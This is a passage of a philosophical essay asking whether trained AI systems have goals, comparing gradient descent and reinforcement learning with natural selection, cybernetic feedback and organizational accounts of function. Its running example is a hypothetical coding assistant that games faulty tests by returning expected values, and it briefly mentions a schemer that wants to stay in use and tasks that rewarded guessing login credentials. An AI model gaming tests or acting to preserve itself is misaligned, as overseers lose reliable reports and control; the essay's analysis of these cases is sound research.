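The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to the wrong process. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through genes that built a brain with a way of learning and a reward system. Each person then acquired values by learning from experience. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Gradient descent changes the network that does the thinking, as a lifetime of learning does.

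The choice of comparison changes what the sweetener is an example of:

| In humans | If evolution corresponds to training | If lifetime learning corresponds to training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers designing the training |
| Genes | Weights | Learning rule and reward function |
| Learning during one life | What the trained system picks up in use | Gradient descent |
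| Enjoying sucralose | A goal that differs from the objective | An objective that differs from the designers' intention |

In the last column, sucralose provides exactly what the reward system responds to, so the problem is the reward itself. The same is true when a coding assistant's test expects a wrong value, and developers could hope to fix that by correcting the test. In the middle column, the objective was right but the system learned a different goal, so better tests wouldn't help.

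Pope also argues that people in the ancestral and modern environments are different people with different experiences, so comparing them is like comparing two training runs rather than watching one trained system in a new situation. Pope adds that no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour anyone for wanting it. By contrast, a language model has read about honesty and helpfulness, as well as reward, before reinforcement learning begins.

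Pope argues that people's values are recognisably related to their experience. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without dogs, however powerful that person becomes. But Pope doesn't claim that people end up wanting whatever their brains reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure and killed someone they loved.

The argument about separate training runs works badly for sweetness. Newborn babies like sweet tastes, and an adult who has never tried sucralose will enjoy it at the first sip. The argument works better for love of dogs, which depends heavily on how a person grew up. So the best comparison may depend on how much of a motive the genes specify.

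Psychologists disagree about how large a role lifetime learning plays, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes connects their dispute with the one over inferring an AI's goals from its training. In a reply to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes says that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, whereas Cosmides and Tooby give lifetime learning a smaller role. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Cosmides and Tooby. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes accepts that developers may search automatically for good settings, as evolution searched among genes, but he expects people to write most of the learning algorithm and to understand it.

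Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that pretraining is more like evolution than learning. Pretraining slowly compresses a vast amount of human text into the weights, much as evolution compressed our ancestors' experience into DNA. In this comparison, learning corresponds to what the finished model does with the information in front of it. Newer systems make this view more plausible, because a model working on a long task can discover things that training never put into its weights.

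Neither comparison fits the starting point very well. Developers usually begin pretraining with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has evolved structure. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, put networks through simulated natural selection before training them. The selected networks did no better than ordinary ones at first, but they performed well after a little training. The journal's editors judged the evidence incomplete. If the result holds up, a baby may have more in common with a pretrained model about to begin fine-tuning than with a random network.

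### What developers can do that psychologists can't

Buller's objection hardly applies to the coding assistant, because its developers have the tasks, tests and rewards on disk and don't have to reconstruct the problems it faced. They can also measure whether Smith's three conditions hold. If they saved copies of the weights throughout training, they can look for the component that finds expected values in each copy, see when it appeared, and check whether it has done the same job ever since.

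AI researchers can also repeat the training with changes. To find out whether faulty tests produced that component, they could fix the tests and retrain, whereas psychologists cannot breed a line of humans whose mothers never nursed. Retraining the largest models is expensive, so researchers often repeat only the last stages or use a smaller network, and the result may not hold for the original model.

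Developers also know what they were trying to achieve, whereas natural selection had no intentions. But knowing the intention can make people overlook what the training actually rewarded, as when Anthropic's tasks rewarded a model for guessing login credentials.

Biologists have evidence from many species over millions of years. Cats, for example, eat almost nothing but meat and have lost the working receptor for sweetness, as we'd expect if sweet taste evolved for finding sugar. AI models are also numerous, but they have similar designs, learn from much the same text and sometimes train on one another's answers, so a motive shared by ten of them may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Their training also changes quickly. Mothers nursed their babies in every generation of our mammalian ancestors, but developers may replace a training objective after a few days, and the next stage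 of training can weaken whatever mechanism the objective produced.

Even so, developers could apply the method of the sibling study to the assistant. In training, returning the expected value raised the reward whenever a test would check it. The assistant couldn't see the grader but could see file names, so developers would predict a mechanism that responds to files with "test" in their names. They could check this by putting a wrong value in such a file and making it clear that nobody will run it. If the assistant still returned the value, it would be responding to the file name even though no test would check its answer, much as people treat an adopted brother they grew up with as kin even though he isn't a genetic relative. Developers can create as many such files as they like, whereas Lieberman and her colleagues had to find families in which the cue didn't match actual kinship.

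## The view that present organisation, not history, makes a system goal-directed

Developers could run the file-name test on the coding assistant without knowing anything about its training. Some theorists think a system is goal-directed solely because of how its parts work together now and how it would respond to changes, and tests like this one uncover facts of that kind. On their view, a system's history explains how it got that way, but a system that came together by accident could have the same goals.

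### Control by error

The modern version of this view grew out of an anti-aircraft project during the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and a goal.

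Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, separate machines that merely serve a purpose from machines that have one built in. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands aren't moving towards any final position. A gun can serve a purpose too, but someone can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose built in, because signals from the target correct its course whenever it points the wrong way. They call this negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error controls the behaviour. Some behaviour that looks purposeful lacks this feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight.

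Like past selection, negative feedback explains a purpose without requiring later events to cause earlier ones. The torpedo turns because of an error it detects before the collision.

A missile that homes in on an aircraft shows how the correction works. Suppose it measures the angle between its heading and the aircraft, and at each step turns back by k times that angle. Then:

new error = (1 − k) × old error

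If the missile starts 8° too far left and k is 0.5, the error shrinks to 4°, 2° and then 1°. If a gust knocks it off course, the same rule brings it back. But if k is 2.5, the missile swings to 12° too far right, then 18° left, then 27° right, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this overshooting to that of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

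Later writers, including Gerd Sommerhoff, Ernest Nagel and Daniel McShea, looked for goal-directedness in patterns of behaviour that many different mechanisms could produce. The two that became standard are *persistence*, which is returning to a path after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, which is reaching the same end from many starting points. A room with a thermostat set to 20°C shows plasticity by warming to 20°C whether it starts at 12°C or 17°C, and persistence by returning to 20°C after someone opens a window for a minute. The missile also shows both, within limits, since a strong enough deflection would make it miss. McShea adds that something larger than the system usually guides it, as the spread of food through water guides a bacterium.

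### Marbles and missing targets

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if you nudge it, it rolls back. It shows persistence and plasticity, yet hardly anyone thinks marbles have goals. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, raise this objection to the cybernetic account in general, because its criteria also fit physical systems that simply settle into equilibrium.

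Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, offers a way to exclude the marble. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, a state in which a system tends to end up from many starting points. Capraru counts an attractor as a "homestate", roughly what the cyberneticists meant by a goal, only if the system gets there partly by adjusting to its circumstances. A homing pigeon changes direction when the wind blows it off course. The marble makes no such adjustment, because gravity and the shape of the bowl alone bring it to the bottom. The thermostat does adjust, which we can check by cutting the wire between its thermometer and the heater. Both parts still work, but the room no longer settles at 20°C.

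Missing targets are a harder problem for this view. A cat may crouch for an hour beside a mousehole with no mouse in it. Its goal still seems to be catching a mouse, but it receives no signals from a mouse, so it has no error to reduce. A defender can answer that the cat's goal depends on what it would do if a mouse came out, which is the same whether or not the hole is empty.

But on this answer, a system can succeed when its designers would say it failed. Suppose a heat-seeking missile turns away from an aircraft to chase a burning flare. It would turn towards anything hot enough, so judging by its dispositions, its goal is to reach something hot, and it succeeds when it hits the flare. Its designers would say that it missed. Still, the description based on dispositions is more useful to the aircraft's pilot, since flares work only because the missile follows heat.

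### Systems that maintain themselves

Mossio and colleagues think that biological functions, and the standards that come with them, arise from the way living systems maintain themselves. The heart, for example, circulates blood, which feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own. On their *organizational account*, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation of a system and that organisation in turn maintains the part. A thermostat helps to keep a room warm, but the warmth does not help to maintain the thermostat. The system must also be differentiated, which means that its parts contribute in different ways. A candle flame helps to keep itself alight by melting the wax it burns, but it has no separate parts that make different contributions.

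This account is meant to achieve what selected-effects theories do without appealing to a history of selection. It explains why the heart is still there, since a body whose heart stopped pumping would soon have no heart. It also provides a standard for what the heart should do, because the body can't persist unless the heart pumps.

Reproduction is difficult for this account, because a sperm cell does nothing to maintain the body that made it. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to such functions. But Capraru cites an argument by Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez that the account can explain them only by becoming a historical theory. Capraru adds the case of *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that changes the behaviour of mice in a way that helps it spread. The change seems to have a function, but it doesn't help to maintain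 the mouse, or the mouse and parasite together.

Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work, but their account has an obvious consequence for neural networks. People build the computers, pay for the electricity and replace failed chips, so a component that finds expected values does nothing to maintain the network that contains it. Heylighen (2026) argues similarly in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI systems have no inherent values. Living things must keep obtaining resources and repairing themselves or they die, and Heylighen traces all value to this need. A thirsty animal looks for water, but if a data centre lost power, the AI would stop and, Heylighen says, take no measures to restore the supply. On this view, a language model has only "acquired preferences", learned from human text and feedback, and its goals come from its users' requests.

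Someone could object that the system should include the company that runs the model. The company sells access to the model and spends the income on electricity and staff, so the model helps to maintain an organisation that maintains it. But this makes the model more like an organ of the company, and any goals would seem to be the company's.

A more effective reply is that a system can steer towards an outcome without needing anything. A homing missile destroys itself when it succeeds, but the pilot it is chasing would still do well to treat it as having a goal. Heylighen may be right that nothing matters to a language model in the way that water matters to an animal, but we can't infer from this what the model will steer towards when it is running.

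Heylighen also concludes that we needn't worry about AI systems wanting to dominate people, arguing that natural selection made animals compete for resources, whereas users favour AI systems that are useful to them. This is an argument from history, and it could fail for Mallen and Shlegeris's schemer, which could want to stay in use for the sake of some other goal, without having a body to maintain. Whether an AI system would respond to a power failure also depends on what its developers let it control, which could change.

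### Functions as contributions to goals

The goal-contribution account defines functions in terms of an organism's goals. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini define a function as a regular contribution to survival, development, reproduction or helping others. On this account, if a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new sugar, the new trait has a function before selection has favoured it. *Teleological Functions* (2021) says the account has the advantage of not requiring a selection history, since we typically don't know what that history was.

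The account needs to exclude accidents. Dong and Piccinini imagine someone whose headache sends them to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. Headaches don't have the function of protecting people from bombs, because they don't do so regularly. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable*, reply that the benefits of a brand-new trait are accidental too. When a patch of light-sensitive cells first folded inwards, the fold happened to reveal where light was coming from. They argue that this became the fold's function only after selection had favoured folds for doing it.

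Requiring a part to perform its function regularly also seems too strict. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, and in a severe enough pneumonia epidemic most lungs might fail to oxygenate blood. Dong and Piccinini (2024) reply in *Rethinking Functions* that what matters is how a part contributes when it does contribute. When a sperm cell helps an animal to reproduce, it almost always does so by fertilising an egg. They also suggest that an effect is regular enough to be a function if natural selection could act on it.

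Hundertmark commented that selection had proved inescapable. This is true only in a weak sense. Whether selection could act on an effect depends on what the trait does now, so two bacteria with the same trait and different pasts would still have the same functions. Hundertmark's other objection is more serious. If lungs can have the function of oxygenating blood when no lung does so, then wombs might have the function of releasing eggs, since it would be useful if they released them. If some lungs must oxygenate blood for lungs to have that function, the function would disappear in an epidemic that stopped all lungs from doing so. Dong and Piccinini say that a function lasts as long as the underlying capacity exists, which rules out the supposed function of wombs but leaves the status of lungs that have lost the capacity unclear.

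Dong and Piccinini define an artefact's function by its users' goals. The coding assistant's function is then whatever it regularly does to help programmers. It could have that function without having any goals of its own, as a can opener does.

### Causal and predictive tests

AI researchers have proposed tests for goal-directedness whose results don't depend on a system's history. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

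Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, the two chances swap. Given time to learn this, a mouse that is after the cheese will start trying to go left, but one with a fixed habit of going right won't.

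By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Once the weights are fixed, the system won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different system. In the game with the coin and the key, the trained player that keeps taking the key is therefore not an agent by itself, whereas Butlin counts it as one. Kenton and colleagues think much of the goal-directedness of such simple systems comes from the process that created them, so their test includes history even though it was supposed to ignore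 it.

Language models are harder to classify because they can adapt without a change in their weights. If a user tells the coding assistant that its tests are out of date, it may write different code. Kenton and colleagues remark that people are easy to test because we can tell them what has changed, and the same is true of language models.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can attribute goals to a system to the extent that this helps to predict its behaviour. For a single choice among n actions, their measure is:

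MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

To calculate maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), we imagine a system that pursues the goal with some reliability, β. It takes each action with probability proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the action's expected value for the goal. When β is 0, the imagined system acts at random, and as β rises, it chooses the best action more often. We pick the β that best predicts what the real system does, then measure how much better this prediction is than guessing.

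Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is ln 2, because the imagined mouse then goes towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8. The average of ln p is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoided it would get the same score, because the cheese's location predicts its movements equally well.

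MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell even for perfect players. A larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes we measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful.

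### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

Researchers have also asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and the choices form consistent rankings. Some of these are rankings that developers presumably never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works:

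1. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies. The ranking they fitted to each model's choices predicted further choices with an average accuracy of 94%.
2. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese for a competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome.
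3. They paired pieces written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with pieces written for one in the bottom third. Three other models, which couldn't see the outcomes, judged 8,400 such pairs.

They also compared prompts that differed in other ways. The percentages leave out ties:

| Prompt | Compared with | How often its piece won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
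| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome didn't reliably improve the writing for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort reliably improved it for 25 of them, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Harmful outcomes led to worse writing, so the promised outcomes could affect what the models wrote. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful outcomes, and the wording alone may have triggered a learned reluctance.

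These preferences don't look much like goals, because they governed the models' choices between outcomes but not the quality of their work. But Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier research in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, so the preferences may affect other behaviour. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested which of two tasks models chose, and the choices tended to match how motivated the models said they were. The results are compatible, because a model can favour one task over another without working harder for a promised reward.

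### Failure and rival goals

History-based theorists object that these accounts have no standard of failure. The mouse that scores 0.19 goes the wrong way one time in five, and a selected-effects theorist can call each wrong turn a failure, like a heart's failure to pump. But MEG would give the same score to a mouse that wanted cheese only four times in five and always got what it wanted. Capraru accepts that a system can have homestates whatever its past, but thinks that a heart is *supposed* to pump only because earlier hearts helped ancestors reach their homestates by pumping.

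van Hateren (2017), in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, looks for a standard inside the organism. On this theory, every living thing contains a process that estimates its own chances of surviving and reproducing, and its behaviour varies more when the estimate is low. An organism would then carry its own measure of how well it was doing. But van Hateren presents the process as a conjecture without direct evidence, and natural selection still has to shape it.

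The other complaint is that present facts don't pick out a single goal. Suppose the coding assistant's code affects its reward only through the tests it passes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases a system's score for the intermediate step is always at least as high as its score for the final result, so their measure could never show that the assistant pursued reward more than passing tests. The problem is more general, since some goal can be found to fit any system, as Mallen and Shlegeris admitted. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we therefore have to decide what counts as a meaningful goal, and that this choice is arbitrary. They make the same point about the choice of variables in Kenton and colleagues' test.

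A defender can reply that history doesn't pick out a single goal either, as Fodor's example of flies and small, dark flying things shows. Someone who cares about present dispositions can at least try to tell the candidate goals apart by experiment. Developers could tell the assistant that it will be rewarded on a particular task for leaving the tests alone, and see whether it still tries to pass them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals may be the ones that still predict its behaviour after changes like this. But developers can only try the changes they think of, and two goals that predict the same behaviour under all of those may still lead to different behaviour in use.

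## Does gradient-based training count as selection?

Applying the selected-effects theory to a neural network assumes that training is a kind of selection. In biology, selection usually needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those traits. Suppose some zebras are striped and some are plain, and biting flies avoid stripes. If the striped zebras leave more foals as a result, stripes spread, and warding off flies becomes the stripes' function. A network in training has no offspring, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists who explain content by function usually also accept functions that come from "some other natural process of selection". We therefore need to know which processes qualify.

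### Selection without reproduction

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) argues that selection can create functions even when nothing reproduces. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that made it reproduce more, or last longer, than its rivals in a population.

Garson's main example is competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. In experiments published in 1963, Wiesel and Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the next few months, most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and this persisted even after the covered eye could see again. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that responded to both, so disuse doesn't explain the change. The active synapses must have driven out the inactive ones. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying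 visual information, because they survived by carrying it.

The argument for this theory is that it does everything the original does without requiring copies: it separates functions from accidents, explains why a thing is there, and allows for malfunction. Many selected-effects theorists already accept that trial-and-error learning creates functions, although it's doubtful that one press of a lever is a copy of an earlier press. Garson thinks it is more natural to say that one disposition outlasts the others.

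Hard rocks on a beach also last longer than soft ones, so the theory seems to imply that hardness is a function of rocks. Garson replies that the rocks aren't a population. Members of a population affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, whereas a soft rock would wear away just as fast if the hard ones weren't there.

Karen Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against one another in the waves, so that the hard ones do wear down the soft ones. Garson answers with a measure called linkage, borrowed from John Matthewson:

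linkage = pairs that affect each other / all possible pairs

In a pyramid of ten rocks, only neighbours grind together. They make up 18 of the 45 possible pairs, which gives a linkage of 0.4. Garson considers this too low for a proper population. In a newborn rat, by contrast, several neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and within two weeks only one is left. If one neuron succeeds, all the others fail, so linkage is close to 1.

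This doesn't fully solve the problem, because three rocks that all touch one another have a linkage of 3/3. Garson can't exclude them for being too few, since only a few neurons compete for a muscle fibre. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) keeps the requirement that members of a population affect one another's chances, and defends it against several critics.

Garson's theory also excludes some kinds of learning. Under Hebb's rule, a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to activate the other. Garson says that if nothing competes with that connection, no selection takes place and the connection gains no new function.

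### One weight without rivals

Gradient descent seems to lack a population altogether. It alters one network, and it calculates which way to go without trying the alternatives. Take a model with a single weight w, which is also its output, and a target of 1. Let the loss be (w − 1)²/2, so the gradient is w − 1. If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, then:

new w = 0 − 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 0.1

The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405. At no point did a worse version of the model exist for this one to outlast.

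We could reach the same weight by selection if we made two copies of the model, one with w at −0.1 and the other at 0.1, measured their losses (0.605 and 0.405), and deleted the one with the higher loss. The remaining weight is again 0.1, but this time we kept it because it did better than the other copy.

Gradient-based training also differs from biological selection in that it can change a weight before the weight has had any effect. Hearts had to pump, and so help animals survive, before selection could favour them for pumping. In the one-weight model, the update is largest when the weight is 0 and contributes nothing to the output. The next update is 0.09, and later ones are smaller still. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.9, the same rule that brings a homing missile back on course. This looks more like control by error than like selection.

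In a reply to CuriousApe11's question about natural selection and gradient descent, a commenter suggests that a better biological comparison is how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. It swims in a fairly straight line while it detects plenty of food and few harmful substances, and otherwise tumbles at random. It reaches food this way without other bacteria having to die.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nevertheless counts stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random sample of the training data at each step, as selection acting on a network's parameters. The paper answers the objection that the gradient biases the variation by comparing training to selective breeding, where people also control how the offspring vary. But breeders still produce some puppies that they decide not to breed from. Stochastic gradient descent has no equivalent step, because its randomness affects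 which examples the software uses and doesn't produce rival networks to choose from.

### Competition inside a network

A real network has many weights, and they affect one another. Suppose two circuits contribute to one output, whose target is again 1. Each circuit has two weights in a row, and its contribution is their product. Both weights in circuit A start at 0.5, so it contributes 0.25. Both weights in circuit B start at 0.1, so it contributes 0.01.

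The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its circuit. All four weights therefore grow by the same percentage at each step, and A's contribution stays 25 times as large as B's. Growth stops when the two contributions add up to 1, with A at 0.96 and B at 0.04. B would have reached 1 if it had trained alone, but it stopped at 0.04 because A had removed most of the error.

Competition can also eliminate a circuit. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose circuit A helps with every example and circuit B with only half of them. A grows until the push from the remaining error balances the shrinkage. B gets a weaker push but shrinks at the same rate, so it shrinks toward zero. This is close to what happened in the kittens' brains, and by Garson's standard it looks like selection. The one-weight model, by contrast, is like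 Hebb's rule without competition.

Most circuits in a large network probably have little effect on one another, so the network as a whole would have low linkage. That needn't matter. Garson roughly estimates a linkage of 0.08 for one region of the hippocampus, but argues that the relevant population is only the synapses competing for the same target. In a large network, the relevant population would be the circuits that affect the same predictions.

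*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes the random starting weights as a pool of variation. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. This happens only once, because nothing adds new variation to what the network has learned, whereas evolution gets new mutations in every generation. On this view, anything useful that wasn't in the original pool must come from the gradient calculation rather than from selection among existing patterns.

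### Random mutation and shared equations

Some training methods do try out variants, and one of them turns out to be closely related to gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, study a simple procedure:

1. Add a small random number to every weight in a network. The numbers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ.
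2. If the loss falls, keep the change.
3. If the loss rises by some amount D, keep the change with probability e^(−βD), and otherwise go back to the old weights. The higher β is, the less often a harmful change survives.

They prove that when the mutations are very small, the average result over many runs is gradient descent:

average change in a weight = −(βσ²/2) × gradient

If the procedure never keeps a harmful change, the average step still follows the gradient's direction, but its size no longer depends on how steep the gradient is. In the one-weight model with σ at 0.1, the procedure would discard half of the first mutations as harmful. The weight would move by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.1 for the calculated step.

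Whitelam and colleagues also tested the result on a network with 7,489 weights. Averaging independent runs of mutation gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. But single runs can look very different, and the match fails if the mutations are too large. The result also doesn't extend to methods in which networks exchange information or change their structure.

This is good evidence that gradient descent and selection by small mutations tend to produce similar networks. It doesn't show that gradient descent *is* selection, because gradient descent doesn't produce and reject mutants. The proof also doesn't involve a population in the ordinary sense, since the mutation procedure only compares one network with a slightly changed version of itself.

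Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, finds a more general connection. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = covariance of fitness and trait + average of (fitness × change in trait)

Here fitness is relative, with an average of 1. The covariance is the part of the change due to some members becoming more common, and the rest is due to members themselves changing. Frank shows that natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and many other algorithms fit the same general form. But a single network is always its whole population, so it can't become more common. Frank derives gradient descent by letting the population's spread shrink towards zero and replacing the covariances with other measures of curvature.

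Frank says the law is a mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis, so we can't use it to work out which processes create functions. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) explains that mainstream teleosemantics treats selection as a cause of traits. Some philosophers of biology think selection is only a statistical summary of what happens to individuals, and the paper argues that this would be a problem for teleosemantics if true. A defender of the mainstream view therefore can't rely on a shared equation alone, and has to show that something in training causes parts to persist in the way that selection does.

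### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning more plausibly counts as selection, because the model tries different actions and the updates make the successful ones more common. In one case, the mathematics is identical to that of evolution.

Suppose a model chooses among several actions and gives each action a a score, θ(a). The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ(b) over all actions b)

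If the scores change over time, the probabilities change as follows, where averages weight each action by its probability:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × (dθ(a)/dt − average of dθ/dt)

Let r(a) be the reward for action a. Raising θ(a) slightly makes a more likely and every other action less likely. The average reward changes at the rate π(a)(r(a) − average r), which is the ordinary gradient.

The *natural* gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. To find it, we look for a direction x that satisfies this equation for every action:

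π(a) × (x(a) − average x) = π(a) × (r(a) − average r)

One solution is x(a) = r(a) − average r, which has an average of zero. If the scores move in this direction, the formula for the probabilities becomes:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × (r(a) − average r)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, with actions in place of types of organism and reward in place of fitness. Training makes an action more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if its reward is below average.

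Practical algorithms usually follow the ordinary gradient, not the natural one. As Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out, this multiplies each score's update by an extra factor of π(a), so rare actions spread much more slowly. With two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, the rewarded action gains probability at these rates:

| Current probability of the rewarded action | Replicator equation | Ordinary gradient |
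| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.051 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

At 1%, the ordinary gradient is about fifty times slower. A larger step size could make up for this at one probability but not at all of them. Hennes and colleagues show the effect in a coin-matching game where the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the time tails becomes the better choice, the ordinary method has made it rare and is slow to raise its probability again.

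The ordinary method is slower, but its updates are less noisy. Models try actions in proportion to their probabilities, so an algorithm that follows the replicator equation has to give extra weight to the rare actions it tries. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this extra weight makes the updates noisier. In the ordinary method, the correction for rarity cancels out.

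The two rules also treat equally rewarded actions differently. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that mixes several fixed policies, or ways of behaving, and learns only how often to use each. The paper proves that under the ordinary gradient, policies with less than the highest reward disappear. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start increases its lead.

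Suppose the coding assistant starts out doing what the user asked 20% of the time, aiming to pass the tests 10% of the time, and following a sloppy habit the other 70%. If every test is correct, the first two earn the same reward and the habit earns less. When the habit has fallen to 7%, the replicator equation gives 62% to doing what the user asked and 31% to aiming to pass the tests, the same two-to-one ratio as at the start. The ordinary gradient gives 80% and 13%. The replicator equation, which is borrowed from evolution, would therefore underestimate how much a small early advantage matters.

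Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model. They fine-tuned it to act as "Alice" half the time and "Bob" the other half. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses otherwise identical questions labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. After this training, the model almost always behaved as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select among such characters when they exist, but not how often ordinary models contain them, because the researchers deliberately built these two in.

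In GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt with its group, the attempts make an unusually good population. An attempt's score depends entirely on how it compares with the others, as Lambert stresses, so every attempt affects every other, and linkage is 1 by Garson's measure. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the rewards produce no gradient when all or none of the attempts succeed, so variation is necessary too.

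Even so, GRPO departs from the replicator equation in several ways, which we can see from the formula in *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (2026):

- It divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage of 0.75 becomes 1.73. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would change nothing, whereas in the replicator equation it would make evolution 100 times faster.
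- It limits how far one round of updates can push the probability of a token.
- It adds a penalty for moving away from an earlier reference model. The replicator equation has nothing that pulls a population back towards its ancestors.

A language model also uses the same weights for many tasks, so making one action more likely in one context can change what the model does in others. The replicator equation doesn't include this effect.

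### Levels of selection

"Is training selection?" is too coarse a question, because several kinds of thing compete while developers produce a model. On Garson's version of the selected-effects theory, each could end up with a different function:

| What competes | What the winners get | Possible function in the coding assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts at a task | A higher probability of similar attempts | Passing that task's tests |
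| Circuits | More influence on an output | Finding expected values |
| Checkpoints (saved versions of the model) | Further training or release | Scoring well on the developers' evaluations |
| Released models | Continued use, and successors based on them | Keeping customers |

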